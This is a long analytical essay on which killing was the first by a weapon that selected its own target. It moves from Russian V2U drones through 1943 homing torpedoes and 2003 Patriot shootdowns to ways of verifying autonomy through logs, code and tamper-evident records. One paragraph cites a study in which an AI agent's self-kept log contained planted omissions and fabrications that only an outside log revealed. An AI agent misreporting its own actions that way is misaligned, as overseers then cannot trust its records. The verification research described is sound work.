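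The best-known V2U attack was on the village of Velykyi Burluk, in the Kharkiv region. On 24 May 2025, Beskrestnov reported that seven of the drones had formed a circle above the village and then dived towards parked vehicles and people at a market. He thought they had recognised one another by coloured markings on their wings. Bondar goes further, saying the drones left a preplanned mission after detecting the vehicles and civilians. To know that, someone would need the mission plan, perhaps from a recovered drone, and she mentions neither.

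Pilots controlling V2Us over the phone network could also have made them circle a village and attack a market. The circling suggests some coordination, but drones can coordinate without selecting their own targets, as the Israeli swarm did. The accounts also don't establish that anyone died, and Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* calls the attack an "attempted strike".

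The V2U's intended targets are unclear. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* describes it as scanning for tanks, rocket launchers, artillery and air defences, none of which would normally be at a village market. Long War Journal suggests that the software might have failed to distinguish civilian from military targets, or that Russia might have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because Ukrainian troops often drive them. Calibre Defence wrote that nobody knew what the drones had been trained to attack.

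Bondar's description of the V2U's software leaves it unclear whether the drone classifies the objects it detects. She writes that it reportedly uses YOLOv5, a popular program for finding objects in images, but also that it recognises things by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". These statements are hard to reconcile, because YOLOv5 normally labels each object it finds. The difference matters because a drone that can tell a tank from a van has a much more specific target profile than one that attacks whatever stands out.

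The summary of her April report also seems to conflict with what she later told Kramer. It says Russia has continued to deploy the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". If those casualties included deaths, the Zaporizhzhia strike was not the first of its kind. But casualties can mean the wounded, and the report's chapter on the V2U doesn't mention any deaths.

A V2U nevertheless quite likely killed someone in 2025. Beskrestnov estimated that May that Russia was using 30 to 50 a day. If Russia flew 30 a day for a month, and one flight in 200 killed someone whom a human had not chosen to attack, four or five of the 900 flights would have been fatal. The "one in 200" is invented, and the true figure for early 2025 could be zero if pilots were choosing all the targets. DroneXL, drawing on the Times, reports that Russia had been testing self-targeting on the V2U for only "several months"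 before May 2026, and that a human still picked the target on some flights. That timing would fit the disappearance of the modems in the autumn better than it fits the attack on Velykyi Burluk.

So no specific death in 2025 can be tied to a V2U that chose its own target. If one occurred, it was most likely at the end of the year, when the drones no longer carried modems, and the victims were most likely soldiers or drivers near the front, where another drone strike would attract little attention. The Zaporizhzhia case became known partly because the victims were civilians in a large city and investigators could reach the wreckage.

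### The strike against the five tests

If Ukrainian officials have described the code accurately, there is good evidence that the drones could choose their own targets. The evidence about whether they were operating autonomously is also better than in Libya or at Bakhmut, because it comes from the drones themselves. A pilot cannot control a drone in flight if it has no antenna. It is still unclear whether this drone was using its targeting software and whether it had chosen a target before it hit the wall.

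Nobody disputes the deaths, which are much better documented than those of "a couple of soldiers" seen from the air. The victims' names and ages and the date are known, and DroneXL reports that Bubynets was pronounced dead at a hospital and that the two men died later of their wounds.

The cause of the deaths is nearly as clear. Explosions are common in Zaporizhzhia, which is about 14 kilometres from the front, but the accounts connect these deaths to one drone, one wall and one blast. Even if investigators mixed up the drones in the group, the mistake might not matter much, because none of them was transmitting. It would matter if one of them had been flying to preset coordinates.

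The weakest part of the claim is that the Zaporizhzhia strike came first. Kokhanovskyy's test took place two or three years earlier, and a V2U could have killed someone in the months before the strike. The strike can still be the first killing with physical evidence that the weapon chose its own targets, but only if older weapons don't count.

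## Older weapons that chose their own targets

In May 1862, Confederate troops retreating from Yorktown, Virginia, buried artillery shells that exploded when someone stepped on them. The shells killed several Union soldiers without anyone having chosen them as targets. If mines count as fully autonomous weapons, the first killing happened then or earlier, more than 150 years before the killings claimed in Libya and Ukraine.

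Mines are the oldest example. Torpedoes that steered towards propeller noise were sinking submarines by 1943. In 2003 an American air-defence battery killed an American pilot after an officer fired a missile, apparently while meaning only to ready the launchers. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, lists four kinds of weapon that militaries have had for decades and that can select and attack targets under defined conditions: the Phalanx ship gun, the Aegis ship-defence system, the Patriot air-defence system and loitering munitions like the Harpy.

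The main difficulty with the recent drones is proving what they did. Most of the deaths from older weapons are well documented, but people disagree about whether those weapons count as fully autonomous.

### What sets each weapon off

| Weapon | Trigger | What the user decides | Left to the weapon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-personnel mine | Pressure of a foot or pull on a wire | Where to lay it | Who and when |
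| American homing torpedo, 1943 | Propeller noise below a certain depth | Where to drop it, usually beside a submarine that has just dived | Whether to attack, and what |
| German homing torpedoes, 1943 | Propeller noise | Rough direction and moment of firing | Which ship |
| Sensor-fuzed munition | Heat or outline of a vehicle | Which column or patch of ground | Which vehicles |
| Harpy | Radar signal | Search area and types of radar | Which radar and when |
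| Patriot in automatic mode | Flight path and lack of a friendly reply | When to turn the mode on, and whether to intervene | Which object to fire at |

The person who lays a mine usually leaves, and the mine may kill someone an hour or forty years later. Mines could be put in a separate category because they stay where they are left, while the other weapons in the table search for targets. Some people instead argue that a mine doesn't select anyone because the victim sets it off. This is a weaker reason, because a radar operator also sets off a Harpy by switching on the radar, and a ship's crew sets off a homing torpedo by running the engines. The Red Cross statement that Rešlová reprints describes all autonomous weapons as "triggered by their environment".

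A sensor-fuzed munition searches for targets for only a few seconds. The shell or bomb releases small charges above a group of vehicles. In a typical design, each charge spins as it falls, sweeping its sensor over the ground in a spiral, and fires a slug of metal downwards if it detects something like an armoured vehicle. In April 2003, an American B-52 dropped such bombs on an Iraqi column. The aircrew chose the column, and the sensors then selected individual vehicles without further human input. Vehicle crews very likely died in attacks like this, but the Pentagon could call the weapon semi-autonomous because a person had selected the group.

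The Harpy can search for up to nine hours, according to the Verge article in Rešlová's casebook. It needs that long because it can dive only on a radar that is transmitting, and air-defence crews switch their radars off to hide. People work close to radars, so a hit could easily kill someone, though the article gives no example of the Harpy doing so. Better-known deaths involve a later relative, the Harop, which Armenian officials blamed for a strike on a bus in Nagorno-Karabakh that killed seven people in April 2016. An operator can choose a Harop's target through its camera, so that strike is weak evidence of autonomous killing. The Harpy could not have been first, because homing torpedoes had been killing people for about half a century when it entered service.

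### The torpedoes of 1943

The American navy called its first homing torpedo, code-named Fido, the Mark 24 mine to conceal what it was. An aircraft dropped it into the sea, where it circled at a set depth while four underwater microphones picked up sound at 24 kilohertz. Once the sound passed a set loudness, a circuit of vacuum tubes steered the torpedo towards it. If the torpedo rose above 40 feet (12 metres), it went back to circling, which kept it from attacking ships on the surface. Its target profile was therefore any noise of that pitch and loudness from below 12 metres.

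Fido probably killed its first victims on 13 or 14 May 1943. On the 13th a British Liberator damaged the German submarine U-456 with a Fido, and the submarine sank the next day. On the 14th an American Catalina sank another submarine outright. Historians disagree about whether it was U-640 or U-657, but neither had any survivors, and submarines of this type carried more than 40 men. The Catalina's attack is the clearer case, because something else may have helped sink U-456 during the day it stayed afloat.

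Germany's first homing torpedo, the Falke, may have killed someone earlier. Three submarines took it on patrol in March 1943. It ran straight for several hundred metres and then turned towards the loudest noise. Accounts credit it with moderate success, but it is unclear which sinkings, if any, it caused that month.

Its successor, the Zaunkönig, went into large-scale use in late September against two Atlantic convoys. German commanders reported sinking 12 escort ships but had sunk only three (a destroyer, a frigate and a corvette). Much of the exaggeration probably arose because crews that dived after firing could only listen for an explosion. The soldiers in Kokhanovskyy's test could not watch their weapons arrive either, but they sent other drones to look afterwards.

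These torpedoes pass most of the five tests easily. They had no radio link, cable or pilot, so nobody could have steered them after launch, whereas a drone with both a manual and an autonomous mode leaves doubt about which one it was in. They killed thousands of people. American and British aircraft fired 204 Fidos at submarines and sank 37, a success rate of 18 per cent, about twice that of air-dropped depth charges. German submarines fired about 650 Zaunkönigs and sank 77 ships.

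It is harder to say who chose the targets. A Fido crew normally saw a submarine dive and dropped the torpedo beside it. The torpedo then had to find the submarine, but there was usually only one nearby. The Pentagon's directive classes homing weapons that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous, provided the user takes care that the chosen target is the only one the seeker is likely to detect. Most Fido attacks would fit that description. By that standard, an aircrew chose the target in the attack that killed the sailors in U-640 or U-657.

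The German torpedoes are a better fit for "fully autonomous". A submarine could fire one at a convoy from deep underwater, without using its periscope, and the torpedo homed in on whichever ship made the most suitable noise. The Pentagon could still count the commander's choice of convoy as selecting a specific group of targets. The Red Cross definition would include the torpedo, since nobody chose which ship it would hit. Sometimes a torpedo homed in on the submarine that had fired it. U-862 had to crash-dive to escape its own torpedo, and U-972 may have been sunk by one.

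### Two aircraft over Iraq

The Patriot was built to shoot down aircraft, and the US Army later adapted it to stop ballistic missiles too. Its radar detects an object, a computer classifies it, and a launcher fires a missile that uses its own sensor to home in on the target at the end of its flight. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes the manufacturer, Raytheon, describing "automated operations" that a human can override.

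Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that in semi-automatic mode the Patriot won't fire until an operator authorises it (a human in the loop), whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (a human on the loop). Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, writes that the engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles, and that the Army at first told crews not to use it. That instruction changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle every step.

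During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot units attacked 11 objects. Nine were Iraqi missiles and two were friendly aircraft.

Late on 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry. The Patriot system's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. This was partly because of the jet's flight path and partly because it did not answer an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer. The inquiry concluded that the jet's transponder had a fault its crew didn't know about. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler kind of query.

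The inquiry listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as one cause, meaning that the battery had no direct voice or data link to its battalion headquarters. The phrase is therefore not an official finding of an autonomous killing. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers had poor information about what else was in the sky.

The summary does not state the engagement mode, but its description fits a person firing. It states that the crew "launched the missile" and had about a minute to decide, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the jet if they had waited. Waiting would not have helped in automatic mode, because the crew would have had to intervene to prevent a launch. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) likewise reports the American finding that the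 crew fired, followed the rules, and were not negligent.

Hawley, however, traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. He writes that the batteries could "remain" in that mode after the Tornado was shot down, which suggests that some were already using it. The accounts are compatible if batteries used automatic mode only against ballistic missiles, because the computer had classified the Tornado as something else. On the available evidence, the computer misidentified the Tornado and a person decided to fire.

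On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery near Karbala shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and their reports to one another made each more confident. By that account, people at the command centre then decided to fire and ordered the launch of two missiles.

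Hawley gives a different account, in which commanders had put the launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. But the batteries stayed in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. When a track appeared, the officer directing the battle from the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare to fire, and either didn't know or forgot that the first launcher to become ready would fire by itself.

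The investigation's wording supports Hawley. The official summary says the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", as quoted in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a weak source because it is a copied news report. An order to reach launch status is not quite an order to launch, and the Post's paraphrase may have lost the difference. Hawley also had good access to evidence. He writes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that his team read inquiry documents and interviewed people who knew about the shootdowns. He has a thesis to defend, since he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, but his account explains the odd wording of the order better than the Post's does.

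By his account, the track was a false ballistic missile created by radar interference, not White's aircraft. The Patriot missile flew to where the ballistic missile should have been, switched on its own seeker, and found White's F/A-18 instead.

If Hawley is right, this is a well-documented death from a weapon in an autonomous mode, 17 years before the retreat from Tripoli. A computer classified the target, the system fired without a person authorising that shot, and the missile's seeker selected the aircraft. The Pentagon's definition includes such a weapon even though someone could have stopped it. An Army board thought someone should have stopped it and recommended a reprimand for the officer, but Central Command announced that nobody would face discipline.

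The claim's weakness is that people had also identified the track as hostile and were preparing to fire at it. If the launchers had waited, the officer might well have ordered them to fire a few seconds later. The system made the final decision to fire, but it didn't override a human decision or choose a target the operators didn't expect.

Some would also count the Tornado, because they consider the crew's decision a formality. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army trained operators to trust the software. Hawley writes that with a poorly trained crew such a weapon becomes "a de facto fully automated system". This is a serious criticism of how the Army used the Patriot, but it would be hard to apply as a definition, because deciding whether a killing was autonomous would require knowing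 how hard the operator had thought before pressing the button. It would also class drone strikes as autonomous if the pilot accepted every target the software suggested.

### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 at a training ground at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. The incident often appears in lists of robot killings because the gun has a computerised mode and early reports raised the possibility of a software fault, which ITWeb reported the defence force was investigating.

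Four days later the defence minister described the accident to parliament in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007). He said eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, firing at ground targets. All were in manual mode, in which soldiers aim the gun and clamp the barrels in position. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, it swung to the left and fired along the row.

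Lekota said the burst was 15 to 20 shots from one barrel in under a second, but a later report gives eight shells in two seconds. One barrel of this gun fires about nine shells a second, so the lower number is easier to believe.

The military inquiry found a mechanical cause. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that a connection broke between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor control. Inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A similar pin had failed in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reports that the police investigation also ruled out software. An outside expert, Richard Young, told Engelbrecht that someone must have been negligent, because the mechanical stops that limit how far the gun can turn appeared to be missing.

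Some caution is warranted because the defence force did not release its full report. Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report* carries an opposition party's demand, made under a later minister, that it be published. But even a software fault would not have made this an autonomous killing, because the gun had no representation of a target and no rule for choosing one. A car that rolls down a hill because its brakes failed hasn't chosen whom to hit, whether the fault was mechanical or in software. Jim O'Halloran of Jane's, a defence publisher, wrongly suggested that a shell had jammed, but he was right that the gun was "not a robot gone out of control", as quoted in Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007).

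### Automatic or autonomous?

People who leave out mines, torpedoes and the Harpy usually argue that these weapons are automatic, not autonomous. An automatic weapon gives a fixed response to a simple signal, as a thermostat does, while an autonomous one is supposed to interpret a complicated scene.

It is hard to separate older weapons from modern drones by whether they follow a fixed rule. Fido turned sound into a voltage and attacked when the voltage passed a threshold. A modern drone's software scores how closely something in a camera image resembles a truck, and attacks when the score passes a threshold. The software does far more computation and no engineer wrote out the steps, but it too normally follows a fixed rule once the drone is in the air.

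A better distinction is how well the user can predict what will trigger the weapon. Someone who drops a Fido can list the things that might set it off. That is much harder to do for a drone with a trained network, because the network may react to a pattern of shadow that no person would notice. This difference is a good reason to worry more about the drone.

The Patriot shows that rules written by people can be unpredictable as well. Its engineers had based the description of an anti-radiation missile on the many types available around the world, not on those Iraq was known to have. The British inquiry found the description much too broad, and a jet coming in to land happened to fit it. Hawley calls this sort of software "brittle", meaning it copes badly with unusual or ambiguous situations. The Patriot therefore has a strong claim to be called autonomous if the test is unpredictability.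 If the test is the complexity of the calculation, it is still much closer to the drone than to the mine.

A requirement for machine learning would at least be a clear criterion. It would exclude all the older weapons here and include the Kargu-2, if STM's description was accurate. It might exclude the Russian V2U, whose software may not classify objects. The published accounts of Kokhanovskyy's test don't explain how his software recognised targets, so it is unclear whether his claim would meet the requirement.

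In its 2021 statement, the Red Cross describes how armies already used autonomous weapons, mostly against certain military objects, for short periods, away from civilians and under close supervision. This description fits systems like the Patriot. The Red Cross evidently thought that machine learning would make an existing problem worse.

### Other reasons to leave them out

Another objection is that the older weapons attacked objects. Fido homed in on a propeller, the Harpy on a radar and the Patriot on what it had classified as a missile. The Lieber Institute contrasts them with the Kargu-2, which it describes as designed to select and attack people. The Red Cross also uses this distinction. It wants to ban all autonomous weapons aimed at people, but only the unpredictable ones among those aimed at objects. The distinction seems a little weak, though, when the object has people inside.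 An aircrew that dropped a torpedo on a submarine knew that dozens of men were aboard.

The same objection would count against the Saker Scout and the drone in Zaporizhzhia, and possibly against Kokhanovskyy's drones.

Human supervision is a good reason to separate the Patriot from a drone that nobody can call back. It doesn't separate mines or the torpedoes of 1943 from the drones near Bakhmut, because none of them could be recalled. It also weakens the case for the Kargu-2 if the operator could cancel an attack, as its manufacturer maintains.

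Finally, people object that an accident is not a targeting decision. This objection rules out the Oerlikon case but is weaker for the F/A-18, because the system did select a target and fire at it, although it misidentified the target. A stricter rule, that the weapon must kill the person or thing it meant to attack, would exclude White's death, but also the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia, where the drone hit a wall on its way to something else.

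| Reason for exclusion | Older cases it removes | Recent claims it weakens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No machine learning | All of them | V2U, and possibly the test near Bakhmut |
| It waited and did not search | Mines | None |
| It was aimed at an object | Torpedoes, sensor-fuzed munitions, Harpy, Patriot | Saker Scout, Zaporizhzhia, and possibly the test near Bakhmut |
| Someone could have stopped it | Patriot | Kargu-2, if its link was working |
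| A person had picked the target | Most Fido attacks, the Tornado | Swarmer's typical missions, and possibly Zaporizhzhia |
| It hit something other than its target | Oerlikon, F/A-18 | Zaporizhzhia |

A definition could exclude the older weapons and leave a recent killing as the first without mentioning artificial intelligence, by requiring that the weapon both search for targets and be aimed at people. That would rule out anti-personnel mines, which don't search, and the torpedoes, the Harpy and the sensor-fuzed munitions, which are aimed at objects. The Kargu-2 would still qualify if it did search for fighters by itself, and so would Kokhanovskyy's drones if their target profile included soldiers on foot.

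## How investigators could tell that no human chose the target

Nobody on the ground could see the software that determined whether the Kargu-2 searched for fighters by itself, or whether Kokhanovskyy's drones were looking for soldiers or only for trucks. UNIDIR wrote after the Libyan case, "An autonomous drone looks just like a non-autonomous one." Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, makes the same point by comparing autonomous weapons with nuclear weapons. Enriching uranium takes large numbers of centrifuges, which are hard to hide, while building a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills. Hobbyists have built paintball turrets that pick their own targets. On a military drone, he writes, autonomy may be "just a setting on an otherwise remotely operated weapon".

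Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, although a treaty banned only one of them. The missiles carried different warheads, so arms inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable physical test for AI systems.

Kallenborn is more hopeful than UNIDIR about what investigators can learn by taking weapons apart. His reasons are that armies now lose so many drones that investigators have plenty of wrecks to study, and that several clues together may be convincing even when no single clue is.

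### Evidence from outside the drone

A manufacturer's marketing is the weakest evidence that a weapon chose its own target. In March 2022, analysts identified a wrecked airframe in photographs from Ukraine as a KUB-BLA, a Russian loitering munition. The photographs were good evidence of the model, but the claim that it could choose its own targets came from the manufacturer (Kallenborn, 2022, *Russia may have used a killer robot in Ukraine. Now what?*). The manufacturer also said the drone could attack coordinates that a soldier had entered, and a photograph of the wreck can't show which mode it was using.

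Witnesses under attack can describe a drone diving on them but usually can't tell whether a human or the drone's software chose them as the target. Kallenborn suggests they might notice the drones reacting faster than any human could, which would be a more useful clue if sensors recorded it. He also suggests counting the drones, since hundreds attacking together are unlikely to have a pilot each. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), the German physicist Jürgen Altmann proposes watching for a swarm that splits into more independent groups than the attacker could plausibly have operators for. Speed is a poor clue on its own, because last-mile guidance also reacts faster than a human once a pilot has picked the target. The number of drones can also mislead investigators, since hundreds can follow GPS routes that people programmed beforehand.

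The soldiers who launched the drone are much better witnesses because they know whether anyone marked a target. But they may have reasons to lie, and they may not understand the weapon. A soldier who switches on an "auto" mode might not know whether the drone will search for targets or only follow the one on the screen. Written or intercepted orders would help. Kallenborn notes that states may overhear plans to use autonomous weapons, and that training and doctrine can make a claim more or less plausible, but outsiders learn of these only if a government releases them.

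Radio monitoring is stronger evidence, because a pilot who steers by live video normally needs a signal from the drone. But a detector may pick up nothing because it is designed for a different kind of signal. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia is switching its cheap Molniya strike drones to digital video*, reports a warning that Ukraine's analogue detectors will stop picking up Molniyas once the switch is complete. Investigators could then mistake a piloted Molniya for one without a pilot. A drone that chooses its own targets may also send video home so that its makers can see how it performed, and someone who detects that signal may wrongly conclude that a pilot was in charge.

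### Evidence from inside the drone

A drone that cannot receive commands is "a strong piece of evidence" of autonomous operation, according to Kallenborn. If investigators have also checked for a cable and for small receivers inside the body, such as a phone modem, they can rule out a pilot who chose the target during the flight. A person could still have chosen the target before launch.

Presetting coordinates is the familiar way for a person to choose a drone's target in advance, but a person could also choose with a picture. The KUB-BLA reportedly lets soldiers upload an image for its software to look for. If the image shows one particular bridge that a scout photographed that morning, a person has chosen the target, even though the drone finds it by machine vision with no radio link. If the image shows a typical tank, the software decides which tank to attack. Both drones would have the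 same camera and computer and no antenna, so investigators would need to recover the image itself to tell the two cases apart.

The radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov was fairly careful about this when he reported the Molniya without a control antenna. He said that navigation, target search and attack were heading towards full autonomy. That is a forecast about Russian drones and does not establish what this one did. InternetUA published his remarks on 1 July 2026, so he must have made them at least two days before the date DroneXL gives.

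The onboard computer is weaker evidence of autonomy than the missing antenna, as the Jetson Orins in other Russian weapons show. Kallenborn argues that a specialised AI chip doesn't prove a weapon is autonomous, but that the lack of one is strong evidence that it isn't. The lack of a chip is strong evidence only for drones that rely on demanding image recognition. The Harpy needs only to detect a radar, and the homing torpedoes of 1943 used vacuum tubes.

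Code from a wreck is even better evidence, and more reliable than code that inspectors read at a military base, because it is the version that flew. Altmann points out that an army could pass an inspection and then quickly upload a different version. Investigators should check whether the program also lets an operator choose the target. If it has both a manual and an autonomous mode, the code shows only that the drone could have chosen the target itself. If it has no manual mode and no place to enter a specific target, the code comes close to proving that the drone made the choice.

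A trained recognition network is harder to interpret than ordinary code. Investigators may find a list of object types, such as "truck" and "person", but the rest is mostly a huge table of numbers. Fujimoto and Benz say that methods for interpreting such networks are not mature enough to produce evidence that all AI experts would accept. It is more practical to run the recovered software on pictures of the place the weapon attacked and see what it selects. This test requires intact files, and Kallenborn warns that military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. The weapon is also usually found by the enemy of the side that used it, who could alter the files, so it would help to have an outside laboratory present when they are first copied.

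The best evidence of who chose the target would be a decision log. A flight log gives the drone's position and altitude, and perhaps its mode. A decision log would also list what the software recognised, the confidence score it assigned, and whether a person or the program gave the command to attack. Even a decision log can mislead investigators. An engineer may have used the label "autonomous" only for the final dive, and a log that starts after the pilot marked a truck would make it look as if the software chose the truck.

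A log can also be false or incomplete when the machine that writes it is the only source. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment on software agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain, which links entries so that later changes become visible, revealed none of them. A second log that the researchers kept outside that software revealed all 28. For a drone, the second log might be a recording at the control station or on another aircraft.

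Even a complete and accurate log may not settle the dispute over what counts as choosing a target. If the log shows that an officer approved a wood as the target area and the software picked a truck in it, two competent laboratories could agree on every entry and still disagree about who chose the target.

### Connecting the drone to the dead

Onboard video is usually better evidence of what a drone hit than of who chose it, because the camera produces the same picture for a pilot as for a program. Some software draws a box around each object it recognises, and a recording with those boxes would show which object was selected and when. But a pilot may have seen the same boxes and picked one. The recording also stops at the explosion, so a person in the last frame may have survived. Where drones send no video, as in Kokhanovskyy's test, investigators would need a surviving memory card or footage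 from another aircraft.

The strongest evidence of what killed someone is a match between the weapon and metal fragments from the body. A pathologist removes the fragments, and a laboratory compares their shape and composition with the drone's explosive charge. Investigators already examine wreckage in a similar way. Kallenborn mentions Conflict Armament Research, which traces the parts of captured weapons, and Libyan engineers did similar work after the strike on Tripoli's military academy.

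Cheap drones often carry mass-produced munitions, so fragments that match one drone might also fit a piloted drone that flew over an hour later. A part with a serial number, or a wreck beside the body, would narrow the possibilities a lot. Even a perfect match doesn't show who chose the target. Investigators can't infer a weapon's mode from the wound, so they need both the fragments and something like the log, preferably from the same drone.

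### Records that an army could not quietly rewrite

Much of this investigation would be unnecessary if armies kept trustworthy records of who authorised each attack. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed a way to do this in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on such weapons. They thought it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option, so they suggested that a treaty instead require armies to be able to show, after an attack, that a person had chosen the target.

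The scheme works like this:

1. The control console saves the video the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A computer turns this record into a short code called a hash. Changing a single bit of the record would produce a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
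3. A device called a "glass box", whose design is public, stores the hash and the time of the command.
4. The console sends both to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately notes when the weapon fires.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes from time to time, while the army keeps the records.
6. If someone questions an attack, the army hands over the record. The inspectors compute its hash again and check that it matches the one they collected.

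The two times matter because a command can only have caused a shot that came after it. The hash in the weapon's own box also shows that the weapon was in contact with that console.

A small attack drone would destroy its glass box when it exploded. In Altmann's 2024 version, such a weapon therefore sends its data to the control station before the attack, and the station stores both hashes. This would suit last-mile guidance quite well, because the pilot marks the target while the link still works. The record would show that a person chose the target, even if jamming then cut the link and nobody saw the drone hit it.

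A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the record since the attack, but not that the operator made a real choice. Gubrud and Altmann saw this problem in the Pentagon's rules, and asked whether an operator must move a cursor onto the target or may just say "Go" when the software presents only one group. They would require a clear, deliberate action by the operator, and a commander who can judge the target without relying on the machine's recognition. An army could follow a much looser standard and still have film of an operator's hands on the controls.

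Attacks that an army leaves out of its records are a bigger problem. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that signatures and outside checkpoints cannot reveal an action that the audited party never logged, because everything it did log still passes verification. *Hearsay* (2026), also about software agents, does not count a log as tamper-evident if only the system that wrote it has signed it, and requires a second writer or some outside anchor. The glass box on the weapon is partly meant to be that second writer, since it can detect a launch or a shot independently. But it can't record an attack by a secret drone that never had a box, so an army could have flawless records of its piloted attacks and no record of an autonomous one.

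Proving that one autonomous attack happened is easier than proving that none did. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* argues that one authenticated action and a complete list of permissions are enough to show that a program exceeded its permissions. For a weapon, the equivalent would be one well-documented strike and a complete list of the targets that people had approved. If the strike's target isn't on the list, no person approved it. An incomplete list would prove very little, because the approval might be among the missing entries.

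### Why armies resist

Altmann doesn't think technology or money is the main obstacle. He writes that armed forces already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks, and that the extra cost would be negligible compared with developing and maintaining the weapons. That is less obvious for a $300 drone, though in his version for expendable weapons much of the equipment would be at the control station.

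The main obstacle is a lack of political will. Armies would consider inspections of their software much too intrusive, and live monitoring could give an enemy useful information about a battle. Altmann proposes that the army keep the records and that inspectors wait, perhaps for months, before requesting any. They would select attacks at random or when something looked suspicious. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise predicts that a lack of political will and the loss of privacy would be large barriers to inspecting military factories.

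Delaying the release of records removes only some of the reasons for secrecy. The records would name an operator and a commander, so they could become evidence in a war crimes case years later. They would also show how well the weapon worked, which an army may want to hide from buyers and rivals as much as from the enemy.

Governments that dislike a ban can also say that nobody could enforce it. Altmann quotes the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which called arms control of such weapons "currently technically unverifiable" but also recommended looking for ways to verify it. He notes that opponents of earlier treaties sometimes used such objections as a pretext. His scheme counters the claim that verification is impossible in principle, but he accepts that it still needs development and testing, including a systematic study of how an army might cheat.

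### A worked example

Suppose a company says that one of its drones chose and killed a soldier in a wood last spring. Using invented numbers, say there is a 90 per cent chance that the drone could select and attack targets by itself. If it could, there is a 60 per cent chance that it was doing so that day. If it was, there is an 80 per cent chance that someone died in the wood, and if someone did, a 50 per cent chance that this drone killed them. The chance that all four are true is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 22 per cent.

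Investigators with a small budget might then ask what to look for first.

| New evidence | Capability | Mode | Death | Cause | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | 60% | 80% | 50% | 22% |
| Targeting code from a similar drone | 99% | 60% | 80% | 50% | 24% |
| A death certificate for a soldier in the wood | 90% | 60% | 100% | 50% | 27% |
| A decision log showing that software chose | 100% | 95% | 80% | 50% | 38% |
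| Fragments from a body that match the drone | 90% | 60% | 100% | 90% | 49% |
| Both the log and the fragments | 100% | 95% | 100% | 90% | 86% |

The fragments raise the overall probability most, even though they are not evidence of who chose the target. Raising one probability from 50 to 90 per cent multiplies the overall probability by 1.8, while raising another from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies it by only 1.1. The fragments also settle whether anyone died, since they came from a body. The log helps with two tests too, because evidence that the drone chose its own target is also evidence that it was able to.

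The log would be more useful than the fragments if the chance that the drone was in autonomous mode were only 20 per cent and the chance that it caused the death were already 90 per cent. The total would then start at about 13 per cent. The log would raise it to 68 per cent, while the fragments would raise it only to about 18 per cent, even if they made it 98 per cent certain that the drone caused the death.

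The log might also show that an operator picked the soldier, in which case the claim fails. Using the original numbers, suppose the log is perfectly reliable. There is a 54 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.6) that it shows the software choosing, which would raise the total to 40 per cent, and a 46 per cent chance that it doesn't, which would reduce the total to zero. The weighted average is still 21.6 per cent, so the existence of an unread log shouldn't make anyone more confident. If the company had read the log and refused to publish it, outsiders would have some reason to go slightly below 22 per cent, but no further, because the army may have ordered the company to keep it secret whatever it showed.

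## Whether it matters which killing was first

Even if investigators recovered both the log and the fragments, some experts would consider the result fairly unimportant. Hitoshi Nasu, then a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, took this view in his June 2021 article on the Kargu-2 for the Lieber Institute. He accepted that armies have good reason to find out whether a weapon worked without supervision, but he called the debate about whether a robot had killed someone "misguided" from a humanitarian point of view. He wanted to know whether the drones could operate within the law of war, whether anyone had used them unlawfully, and who was accountable.

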